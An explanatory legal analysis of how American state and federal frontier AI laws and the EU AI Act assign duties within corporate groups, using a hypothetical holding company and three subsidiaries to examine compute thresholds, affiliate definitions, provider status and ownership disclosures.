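# Company groups and the reach of frontier AI rules

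## Why it matters which company a frontier AI rule names

Frontier AI rules are laws that place safety and reporting duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual duties are to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, to assess new models for those risks and to report serious incidents to a public authority. The rules assign these duties to whoever trains a model with more than a set amount of computation, or whoever puts a model on the market under their own name. In practice, this is a company. But many AI companies belong to groups of legally separate companies that are under one owner and share chips, staff, data and trained models. When two or three members of a group build a model together, it can be unclear which of them a rule binds, and the rule may bind none of them.

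Three American states have such laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although the Illinois duties to publish a risk framework and hire an outside auditor start only in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act has bound providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. The US Congress has only a bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). On 19 November one of its authors, Representative Lori Trahan, released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to a press release via Targeted News Service. If the bill does not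 pass before the present Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one, where Democrats are set to hold both chambers (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

### Why a parent does not normally answer for its subsidiary

A legal entity is anything that can own property, sign contracts, owe money and go to court in its own name. A registered company is one, so the word "person" in a statute generally includes companies as well as human beings.

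In law, a company is a separate person from its owners. The classic case, from England, began in 1892, when Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, sold the family business to a new company. Salomon held 20,001 of its 20,007 shares, and his wife and five children held one each. The company soon failed, and its liquidator (the official who winds up an insolvent company) argued that Salomon should cover its debts. In 1897 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected that argument because the debts belonged to the company, not to Salomon.

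This separation comes with limited liability, which means that shareholders can lose what they put into a company, but its creditors cannot take their other property. The same is true when the shareholder is a company, so if a subsidiary owes a fine for breaking a safety law, the authority can normally collect only from the subsidiary. Courts make exceptions, for instance where owners have used a company to commit fraud, and a legislature can write a statute that applies to the owner directly.

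Unlike a subsidiary, a department is legally part of the firm, so if a firm's research department trains a model, the firm has trained it. If the firm moves the same researchers and computers into a subsidiary, a different legal person trains the next model.

A parent is a company that controls another company, called its subsidiary. If the parent holds all the shares, the subsidiary is wholly owned. A holding company is a parent whose main business is owning other companies. Two subsidiaries of the same parent are sister companies, as Google and the self-driving company Waymo are under Alphabet. An affiliate can be a parent, a subsidiary or a sister company. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person". A company is therefore an affiliate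 only in relation to another company. Whether it is one depends on control, which is easy to establish for a wholly owned subsidiary and much harder for an investor with a third of the shares and a seat on the board.

Most company groups exist for ordinary business reasons, not to escape regulation. Companies buy other companies and keep them as separate legal entities, lenders want their collateral in a company with no other debts, and a new venture may attract investors who want a stake in it alone. An AI developer that keeps its data centres in one company and its consumer apps in another is organised the way industrial firms have been for more than a century.

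### What the rules count, and why

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, over a very large number of small steps. The steps consist of multiplications and additions, and the total number of these is the model's training compute. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. (With "per second" attached, the same unit measures the speed of a chip. The laws count the total.) For language models a rough formula is

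compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of a word in the training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how each weight should change takes about four more. A model that applies a trillion weights to each of 13 trillion tokens therefore needs about 8×10^25 operations.

The American threshold is a little higher, at 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second would take nearly 8,000 years to reach it, and 30,000 such chips would take a little over three months. The number first appeared in American policy in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order used it as a placeholder until the Department of Commerce wrote a fuller technical definition. All three state laws and the federal bill now use the same number.

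Lawmakers care about dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon or to carry out a cyberattack unaided, and they use compute as a proxy for them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI written soon after California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, explains why. Capabilities tend to rise with compute, which is a simple quantity that a regulator can verify. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, so they know early whether a law will cover them. The paper adds that compute is difficult to manipulate and correlates more closely with performance than the number of weights or the size of the dataset does.

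The weakness of a compute threshold is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As algorithms improve, developers reach the same capability with less compute, and a fixed threshold misses models it should cover. Lawmakers have responded in different ways. The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model likely to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version dropped this test and narrowed coverage to models whose training cost more than $100 million. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, is in its top risk category, and lets the Commission designate models below that threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, would let the Department of Commerce raise the compute threshold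 but not lower it.

Total training compute is difficult to manipulate, because a developer cannot train a strong model without doing the computation. But a company group can choose which of its companies does each part, and that choice may cost the group almost nothing.

The American texts also filter developers by size. The state laws reserve their heaviest duties for large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The federal bill's test covers the preceding 36 months and requires both revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development, with higher figures for a top tier. These tests are meant to spare small firms. Representative Scott Franklin described the target as "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" in a press release from the office of Representative Obernolte,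 the bill's lead sponsor. The size tests combine the financial figures of a developer and its affiliates, but whether their compute is also combined is a separate question.

### Four companies and one model

Suppose a holding company (H) wholly owns a research lab (L), a company that owns the chips (C) and a company that sells products (P). The three subsidiaries build one model together. L pretrains it, which means training it on a vast body of text so that it acquires general abilities. C then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to favour whatever scored well.

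| Company | Business | Yearly revenue | Operations spent on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Owns L, C and P | None of its own | None |
| L | Research lab | None | 8×10^25 |
| C | Owns the chips | None from outside the group | 4×10^25 |
| P | Sells products | $600 million | None |

Training the model has taken 1.2×10^26 operations, a fifth more than the American threshold, and the group's revenue is $100 million above the line for a large developer. If one company had done all of this, it would clearly be a large frontier developer in California, and in New York and Illinois once their laws take effect. It would have to publish a risk framework and report incidents. Because the work is divided within the group, it is less clear who has to report.

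L has a good claim to be the developer in the ordinary sense, since it designed the model and began the training, but it stopped short of 10^26 operations. C trained the model past that threshold, but it performed only a third of the operations, and the model came from L. Owning the chips doesn't make C responsible either. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on model developers, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 also put duties on companies that supply computing power. H presumably approved the plan and paid for it, and P has the customers and the money, but neither company trained anything.

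In Europe, the open question is instead which of the four counts as the model's provider. The model's size is hardly in doubt, because L's run alone is eight times the EU threshold.

### How a group can fall outside a rule

There are three ways for this to happen, and they call for different remedies.

*No member meets the trigger.* If a regulator or a court counts each company's operations separately, L has 8×10^25 and C has 4×10^25, so no member has trained a frontier model. The rules then don't apply to a model they would otherwise have covered. The size test has the same weakness if a law leaves affiliates out of it, because L and C earn nothing from customers. The three state laws do include affiliates in that test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definitions and thresholds as close copies of those in California's law and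 New York's amended one, so a drafting choice about groups in one of the three, including a mistaken one, is likely to recur in the others.

*The wrong member carries the duty.* Suppose the law does count all 1.2×10^26 operations and assigns them to C, because C was doing the work when the total crossed the threshold. C must then explain publicly how it judges whether the model could help someone make a weapon, but its staff run data centres. L's staff chose the training data and tested the model, and P's staff decide which customers get access. The group complies if C publishes a document, even though C makes few of the decisions the document describes.

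*The member that carries the duty lacks the information or the money to perform it.* Suppose this time that L is the developer, which seems the natural choice. Illinois will require a large developer's framework to cover how it secures unreleased model weights, but those weights may sit on C's machines. Illinois will also require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. If something goes wrong in C's data centre, C's engineers learn those facts first. Because L and C are separate legal persons, it is an open question whether L has learned them too before anyone at C tells it. A common owner can order its companies to keep one another informed, and a sensible one would, but it could also find it convenient not to.

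A lab's lack of money is less of a problem for ordinary fines than for larger liabilities. Levi and colleagues give the Illinois maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A group that has just paid for a training run on this scale would hardly let its lab go bankrupt over such a sum. The federal bill would let the government restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and a July 2026 summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) puts the penalty at up to $10 million per violation per day. A lab with no revenue could pay such penalties only up to the value of its assets, which limits the threat unless the law can reach H or P.

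Adding up the group's compute would solve the problem of no single company triggering the rule, but it would not settle which company should report or give that company access to the others' records. Placing the duty on H would reach the group's money, but the work might fall to a few finance staff with no experience of safety evaluations.

All of this can happen without bad faith. H's group might have had its present structure for years before anyone proposed a compute threshold, and if a literal reading of a statute leaves a gap, that isn't evidence that any company has used it.

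The wording matters most in the federal bill. According to the same July summary, the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models. If that provision remains in the updated text and the federal definition of a developer misses groups like H's, states probably could not fix the omission themselves.

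## How American frontier AI laws treat affiliates

The three state laws share one definition of an affiliate. It covers control that runs "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries", so a company four layers down in a group counts as an affiliate, just as one the parent owns outright does. None of the three laws defines control. Counsel Stack, a legal research site, reproduces California's wording from the state code. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the text of the bill (S 8828) that rewrote New York's law in 2026, uses identical wording. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text has the same definition but predates the bill's final passage. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the enacted Illinois law as a close copy of the other two, which suggests that it kept the definition.

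Although the definition of "affiliate" is broad, the operative text of New York's law uses the word only where it defines the term and where it defines a large frontier developer. The Illinois text does the same. Under these laws, belonging to a group matters only for measuring a developer's size.

### The training test comes first

A company's affiliates become relevant only once the company itself qualifies as a frontier developer. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that intends to pass the threshold is therefore a frontier developer from the first day of training, months before it reaches 10^26 operations.

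According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, license or host models developed by others are not frontier developers, and neither are companies that build applications on top of those models. In the earlier example, this excludes P, which sells the products, and would exclude C if C only rented out its chips.

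The $500 million revenue test, which counts affiliates' revenue, applies only to a developer that has met the compute threshold. Suppose that L, the research lab, had done all 1.2×10^26 operations itself. L has no revenue, but its sister company P has $600 million, so L would be a large frontier developer. In the original arrangement, L and C may each fall short of the compute threshold. If they do, neither is a large frontier developer, however much P earns.

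Counting affiliates' revenue also leaves the duties with the developer itself. P's sales make L a large developer, but only L has to publish the framework and file the reports. The sales don't make P a developer or impose any duties on H, the parent.

| Text | Compute of affiliates | Revenue, with affiliates | AI spending, with affiliates | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No clause adds it | Over $500 million | Not tested | Previous calendar year |
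| New York RAISE Act | No clause adds it | Over $500 million | Not tested | Previous calendar year |
| Illinois SB 315 | No clause adds it | Over $500 million | Not tested | Previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, large | No clause adds it | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Preceding 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | No clause adds it | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Preceding 36 months |

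The compute column matters most. The legislatures wrote "together with its affiliates" into the revenue test but left it out of the definition of a frontier developer a few lines away. The drafters probably pictured one company training one model, and brought in affiliates only so that a rich group's lab couldn't pass for a small business. But a lawyer for H's group would argue that the omission was deliberate, and American courts often read such a contrast that way.

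California and New York refer to the computing power that "the person" has used or intends to use. Illinois and the federal bill refer to training a frontier model "using" enough computing power, without specifying whose, which makes it easier to count a sister company's contribution. New York and Illinois also define a person broadly enough to include a joint venture, while California's list of definitions does not. None of this is an aggregation rule, but it would give some support to a regulator who wanted to treat a group's training run as one run.

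A smaller question is whether sales between affiliates count as revenue. C has no customers outside the group, but if it bills L for chip time, it has revenue in the ordinary sense. Accountants remove such internal sales from a group's consolidated accounts to avoid counting the same money twice. The laws refer to the gross revenues that a developer and its affiliates "collectively" had, which could mean the consolidated figure or the sum of each company's revenues. The difference doesn't matter for Alphabet, but it could determine whether a group with $450 million in outside sales and a busy internal chip business meets the revenue threshold.

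### What a large developer has to do

In New York, a frontier developer of any size must:

- publish a short report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, giving its release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company;
- report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
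- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models.

A large one must also:

- write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days;
- add to each model report a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played;
- send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally;
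- file a statement about its ownership and pay a share of what it costs the state to administer the law.

Illinois divides the duties in the same way and adds a yearly independent audit for large developers from 2028. California's law requires no ownership statement and gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, but its revenue test and framework duty are the same as New York's, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

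The size test determines most of a developer's obligations. The basic model report contains mostly product information and doesn't have to cover what the model could do if misused. The main penalty clauses in New York and Illinois apply only to large developers, so a small developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but can't be fined under those clauses. Because the legislatures counted affiliates' revenue, a lab with no sales but a high-revenue parent qualifies as large and can be fined, at least if the lab does its own training.

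### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The federal bill has three tiers. As under the state laws, a company of any size enters the lowest tier by training a frontier model. It must then publish a report on each model and promptly report serious incidents.

A developer that also passes the $50 million revenue test and the $1 billion spending test is a large frontier developer. It must publish a framework, have an outside auditor check each year whether it follows that framework, regularly summarise the risks from internal use, and file a disclosure statement. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending is classed as very large, and would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Department of Commerce. The assessor would judge both whether the framework is good enough and whether the company follows it,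 and would report at least every six months.

The bill measures both figures over a rolling 36-month window that moves forward on the first day of each month. This is steadier than the states' test, under which a group whose revenue falls to $490 million in one calendar year stops being large in the next. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the spending figure includes money for development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company's accounts treat it. A group therefore can't reduce the figure by booking a data centre as an asset rather than an expense, although a company like C might argue about how much of a shared data centre is for AI development.

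A developer has to pass both tests, so the federal and state lists of large developers would not match. A lab that has spent $3 billion and earned $100 million over three years is large under the federal bill but not in any of the states. H's group could be large in the states but not under the federal bill. At $600 million a year, its revenue is 36 times the federal threshold, but it would be large under the bill only if it had also spent $1 billion on AI. A lab that spends heavily and sells nothing is not large under the federal bill or in any of the states unless it has an affiliate with revenue.

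### An affiliate "through an intermediary"

That makes the definition of an affiliate more important in the federal bill than in the state laws, but the federal definition is less carefully written. The sponsors' text of 22 July defines an affiliate as an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", or that is, through such an intermediary, controlled by the other entity or under common control with it. This definition omits the word "directly", which the state laws include.

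Read literally, this definition covers a grandparent but not a parent. H owns L directly, so it doesn't control L through an intermediary and isn't its affiliate. H would become an affiliate if it put an empty company between itself and L. Sister companies are harder to classify. H controls both L and P directly, so they are affiliates only if H itself counts as the intermediary. But if H has a controlling founder, the founder controls both companies through H, which makes them affiliates. There is no obvious reason to count P's sales towards L's size in a group with a controlling founder but not in one with scattered shareholders.

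The difference could be large in practice. Suppose again that L trains the model alone. If P isn't an affiliate, L has no revenue to count and fails the $50 million test, however much it spends. L would still have to publish model reports and report incidents, but it would not need a framework, an audit or a disclosure statement.

This looks like a drafting error. The usual American formula, which comes from securities regulation, covers control "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries", and the bill's wording seems to be a botched abridgement of it. The bill shows other signs of haste, such as referring to its numbered definitions by letter. It cites "subsection (l)" for the compute threshold, which is in the twelfth definition. Since l is the twelfth letter, somebody apparently renumbered a draft and forgot to update the cross-references. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill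 introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the sponsors took the bill out of a broader one, the Great American AI Act, and moving text between bills can easily introduce errors.

If the bill passed in this form, a court would have good grounds to read the missing word "directly" into it. Otherwise, a phrase meant to cover company groups would miss the most common kind, and a developer's tier would depend on whether its owner controlled it through an intermediate holding company. But American judges also tend to apply statutes as written, and a group contesting its tier could cite the California and New York laws, which both predate the bill, as proof that lawmakers know how to include direct control. That argument would probably fail, but the litigation might take years.

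Nothing else in the July text closes the gap. The bill doesn't define control, and it would let the Department of Commerce write rules on frameworks, assessors, procedures and thresholds, but not on the meaning of "affiliate". In August, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) listed only the introduced version of the bill. The updated version that the sponsors summarised in November may be worded differently, and a few extra words would close the gap.

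The slip would also affect the bill's emergency powers, the only part of the four texts that puts obligations on affiliates themselves. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could order its developer to suspend or restrict work on it, and the order would also bind "each affiliate". It could still reach a sister company outside the definition, because it would bind anyone who knew of the order and helped the developer carry on.

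The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing new obligations on developers for incident reporting, outside audits and disclosures about catastrophic risk. For this purpose, a developer is any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no minimum for compute or size. A group that fell outside the federal duties would therefore still be shielded from new state duties in these areas.

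### Statements about ownership

A regulator can't apply a group-wide size test without knowing who is in the group. New York, Illinois and the federal bill all require every large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement, apparently to provide this information. In New York and Illinois, from 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement. Under the federal bill, the duty to file would begin a year after enactment.

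The statement lists the developer's names, offices, contact people and owners. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 percent of the developer or did so in the preceding five years. (A beneficial owner is whoever benefits from the shares, even if they are registered in another name.) If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50 percent.

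All of these people and companies are above the developer in the ownership chain. If H is private, L's statement will list H and any investor whose stake in H amounts to 5% of L. It won't list C or P, because neither owns any part of L. An official who reads it will learn that L has a parent, but not which company holds the chips or whose revenue made L count as large.

If H trades on a stock exchange, the texts can be read in two ways. The 5 percent threshold may apply because L's own shares are privately held, in which case L would name H and every fund with a large enough stake in H. Or the 50 percent threshold may apply because L's ultimate parent is publicly traded, in which case L would probably name only H. A listed developer with no parent and no majority shareholder would have no owners to report.

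AI labs often have large minority investors, some of which also supply their computing power, and it can be hard to tell whether such an investor controls a lab. Because of the 5 percent line, the statement gives the regulator the names of these investors, but it doesn't reveal the contracts or voting rights that would settle the question.

A more basic limitation is that only large frontier developers have to file. If H's group maintains that neither L nor C trained a frontier model, nobody in the group has to submit anything, so the statement can't be used to detect the arrangement that would keep the group outside the law. The statement is more useful once a developer has registered, because all three texts require a new one whenever ownership of a frontier model changes. They also require one every two years in New York, and every year in Illinois and under the federal bill. If L registered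 and then sold its model to P, the regulator should learn of the sale.

The regulators may also be able to ask for more than the listed items. New York's statement must contain "all the information required by the office", the new AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and Illinois uses the same phrase for its emergency management agency. A developer could argue that the phrase only introduces the list that follows, but that argument is weak in New York, because another section lets the office write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Requiring a chart of the developer's affiliates, showing which of them train models and how much computing power each has, seems well within that power. The federal bill is narrower. It would let the Department of Commerce prescribe the form and manner of the statement,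 but it has no phrase about further information.

### Who could change the definitions

New York has gone furthest in preparing to administer and enforce its law. Its AI office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On 10 November it opened a portal where developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

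The office does not appear to have issued any rules yet. It could issue one explaining how it will count operations when two members of a group train one model. Because the statute leaves so much unsettled, even an informal statement would influence companies deciding whether to register. But the office couldn't change the definition of a frontier developer, and a rule that added affiliates' compute to the training test would invite a lawsuit.

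New York would need an amendment for that, and one may be coming. According to *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026), a proposed second version of the RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit the computing resources AI companies use. Such a limit would have to specify whose resources it covered, and for a group like H's it would soon have to address affiliates. Under the existing law, the office will also recommend updates in yearly reports from January 2028, and Illinois's agency will do the same from 2029.

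The federal bill is the least flexible of the four. The Department of Commerce would review the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years, and would have to set them to cover the developers whose work poses catastrophic risk, but it could only raise them. If a review found that some of these developers fell below the thresholds, for example because groups had spread their spending over companies that didn't count as affiliates, only Congress could fix the problem.

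California will probably take up the question first. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess each year whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still fit the technology, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The review doesn't have to cover "affiliate" to address the missing compute clause, which belongs in the definition of a frontier developer. The Legislature would have to enact any change the department recommends.

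## How the EU AI Act treats company groups

The EU threshold depends on the computing power used to train a model, regardless of who did the computing, while the American thresholds depend on how much a developer has used. A group therefore gains little in Europe by dividing a training run among its members. It is less certain which member owes the resulting duties and how large a fine it could face.

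The Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the model's provider. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers must also keep technical documentation and give information to the companies that build on the model, unless the model is open-source and meets certain conditions. This exemption doesn't apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Providers of those models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models and the machines they run on.

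### The provider of a shared model

Under Article 3 of the Act, a provider is a person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not customers pay. The definition combines developing a model with placing it on the market, and a group can assign these tasks to different companies.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are the main aid to reading the Act. They set out the interpretation the Commission will base its enforcement on, though they don't bind the courts. They don't mention subsidiaries or affiliates, but their examples about an "actor A" and an "actor B" apply fairly well to the holding company H, the lab L, the chip owner C and the seller P.

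| Arrangement | Likely provider of the model |
|---|---|
| L trains the model and sells it under its own name | L |
| P has L and C develop the model, and sells it under P's name | P |
| L trains the model for itself and supplies it to P in the EU, which builds an app on it | L |
| H coordinates a consortium of the other three, which releases the model | Usually H, possibly the consortium |
| L supplies P outside the EU and clearly rules out use in the EU, but P sells an app there | P |

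P can be the provider of a model it commissioned, even if none of its staff has ever trained one. In the third row, P is still the provider of its app, which the Act regulates separately as an AI system.

The case is harder when L trains a model on its own initiative and P sells access to it under P's brand. L has not marketed the model under its own name, and P has neither developed it nor had it developed. In slides for a German conference, Hüger and Radtke (2025) list this kind of split among the Act's "Umgehungspotenziale" (openings for circumvention), since bringing in a limited-liability subsidiary separates development from marketing.

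The Commission would probably answer that L became the provider when it made the model available to P. This reading fits the Act's purpose better than its wording, since L may never have put its name on anything. A court could also decide that P had the model developed, because H arranged for L to build what P would sell. A court is very unlikely to conclude that a model on sale across Europe has no provider. The more likely problem is that the group can largely choose its provider by deciding who commissions the work and whose name goes on the product. It might choose a sales company that knows little about the model.

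No other company has fallback duties for the model. EU product law often gives duties to importers and distributors, but the definitions reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* tie both roles to AI systems, not models. A company that only resells a sister company's model has no duties for it unless it counts as the provider. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing the model on the market, unless the open-source exemption applies. P could be the representative if it has an office in the EU, for example in Dublin.

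### Adding up the compute

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The article doesn't mention who performed them. The European Commission tells providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

Training compute includes every operation that directly helped to update the weights, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It also includes generating synthetic training data (text or other material produced by a model), unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. If it starts from existing weights or merges several sets, it must add the compute used to produce them.

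The total for H's model is therefore twelve times the threshold, and dividing the work among more companies wouldn't lower it. If twelve sister companies each added 10^25 operations to the same weights, the last would still hold a model trained with 1.2×10^26 operations.

Developers need not count compute used for evaluations, exploratory research, or training auxiliary models such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning. The most useful exclusion for a group applies to distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The developer need not count the compute used to train the larger model. L could use 8×10^25 operations to train a large model that it never sells, and P could distil it into a product using 9×10^24. P would have to count the compute used to generate any private data with the larger model, but its total could still stay below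 the threshold.

A single company could do the same, so this isn't a loophole specific to groups. It is also limited, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The Commission expects the provider to make an estimate before the main pretraining run begins, and accepts an error margin of 30 percent. If L is the provider, it should notify the Commission while it is still planning the model. If P is the provider, it has to estimate runs that L and C will carry out.

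P can write a reporting duty into its contracts, or H can order the others to cooperate. For high-risk AI systems, which include tools for recruitment and border control, providers and their suppliers must agree in writing on information and technical access. The Act appears to have no matching rule for a company that supplies chips or training to the provider of a general-purpose model.

Inspections raise the same difficulty. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs evaluations and fines, the Commission can demand that a provider give it access to a model's weights and to the infrastructure that hosts the model. If C owns that infrastructure, L needs C's help to comply, and C's refusal would be a poor excuse because the two are sister companies.

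### When further training creates a second provider

The Commission treats a model's large pretraining run and any later development "by the provider or on behalf of the provider" as part of the same model. A downstream modifier is a company that changes the model but is distinct from the original provider and doesn't act for it. It becomes a provider itself if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

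C used 4×10^25 operations to modify a model that had taken 8×10^25, or half as many. If C acted independently, it would itself be a provider with all the duties for systemic risk, although it would have to document only its changes. If C acted for L, L would be responsible for everything. The second reading is more natural for two companies that one owner has assigned to one project. However, the Commission says that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model, and either company could point out that the weights were on C's machines.

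Either way, someone is responsible for H's model. The test leaves a gap only near the threshold. Suppose that L trains a model with 9×10^24 operations and C, acting independently, adds 2.9×10^24. The total is 1.19×10^25, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. But L's own model was below the threshold, and C added slightly less than a third of L's compute, so C isn't a provider under the indicative test. If eight more companies in turn each added just under a third of the compute already used for the model they received, they could multiply the total by almost ten.

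This gap is in the guidelines rather than the Act, and a real company group probably couldn't rely on it. Sister companies that pass a model along at their owner's request are not independent of one another. The one-third figure is also only an indicator of significant change, and the Commission could still designate the resulting model.

The test seems to have stayed the same in 2026, though sources differ on the guidelines' dates. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two, 28 April and 18 July 2026, but the content it describes matches the July 2025 version. The European Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives only one publication date, 18 July 2025. The Commission could revise the test without going back to the legislature, and it has already changed a related number after consultation. According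 to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the consultation paper suggested 10^22 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The final guidelines use 10^23.

### Handing a model to a sister company

The duties also depend on someone placing the model on the EU market. That happens when a company first supplies it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", with or without payment. The definition has no exception for supply within a group.

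The Commission refers readers to its Blue Guide, a 2022 handbook on EU product rules, for general guidance on placing products on the market. The handbook says that making a product available requires an offer or agreement between at least two legal or natural persons to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in the product after the manufacturing stage. L and P are two legal persons, so a licence from L to P fits this description even if P pays nothing. If L's research department passed the model to L's sales department, that would not count as making it available, because both departments are part of the same legal person.

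Legal separation can therefore work against a group. H might want to argue that L and P are different companies when the Commission asks who developed the model, but one business when L hands the model over. The Act's wording does not support the second claim.

By contrast, L probably places nothing on the market when it sends C a half-trained model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and in the Blue Guide's terms, the model is still being manufactured.

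If L and P are both outside the EU, the handover doesn't take place on the EU market either. But once P sells an app there, the European Commission treats the model inside it as being on the EU market too. L is then the provider unless it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case P is. This rule makes sense when a lab doesn't want its model used in the EU and its customer is unrelated. In a group, the common owner H could have L exclude the EU in its licence and then tell P to sell there anyway, which would move the duties to P. The Commission could reply that an exclusion is hardly unequivocal if H intends P to ignore it.

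### Models that stay inside the group

The Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU, even if the company doesn't sell the model. Under Recital 97 of the Act, the duties should not apply to an "own model" used in purely internal processes that meet neither condition, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals only help to interpret the articles of an EU law and can't create duties by themselves, so Recital 97 alone doesn't settle whether the duties apply to H's model.

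Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is more cautious than the Commission. It concludes that internal models and systems are "not obviously within the scope" of the Act, whereas California's SB 53 expressly mentions internal use. Apollo offers four readings of the Act that might bring them within its scope. One relies on the phrase "putting into service", which would cover a developer that makes an internal AI system available for its own use in the EU.

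That phrase applies to AI systems, not to models on their own. But under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service counts as having placed the model on the market. If L's engineers in Paris use an internal coding agent, the model behind it could be covered. If only engineers in California use it, this argument fails.

The exclusion in recital 97 doesn't quite fit if P's staff in Europe use L's model for their accounts, because the model is not P's "own model" and L has supplied it to another company for use. Read literally, the exclusion applies less clearly to a model shared by two sister companies than to one that a single company keeps to itself. A court might avoid this odd result by treating the group as a single user, but the Act doesn't define "internal".

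The Act's drafters did consider at least cross-border circumvention. Slaughter and May (2026) explain that the Act covers non-EU providers and deployers of AI systems whose output is used in the EU, partly to stop firms from sending European data abroad for processing and bringing back only the results. But this clause does not cover general-purpose models as such, and it addresses where processing happens rather than how a firm arranges its subsidiaries.

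### When EU law treats a group as one

EU competition law applies to "undertakings", a concept that the Act's definition of a provider does not use. In *Höfner and Elser* (1991), the EU's Court of Justice defined an undertaking as any entity engaged in an economic activity, whatever its legal form. The Court had already held in *Hydrotherm* (1984) that one undertaking can consist of several legal persons.

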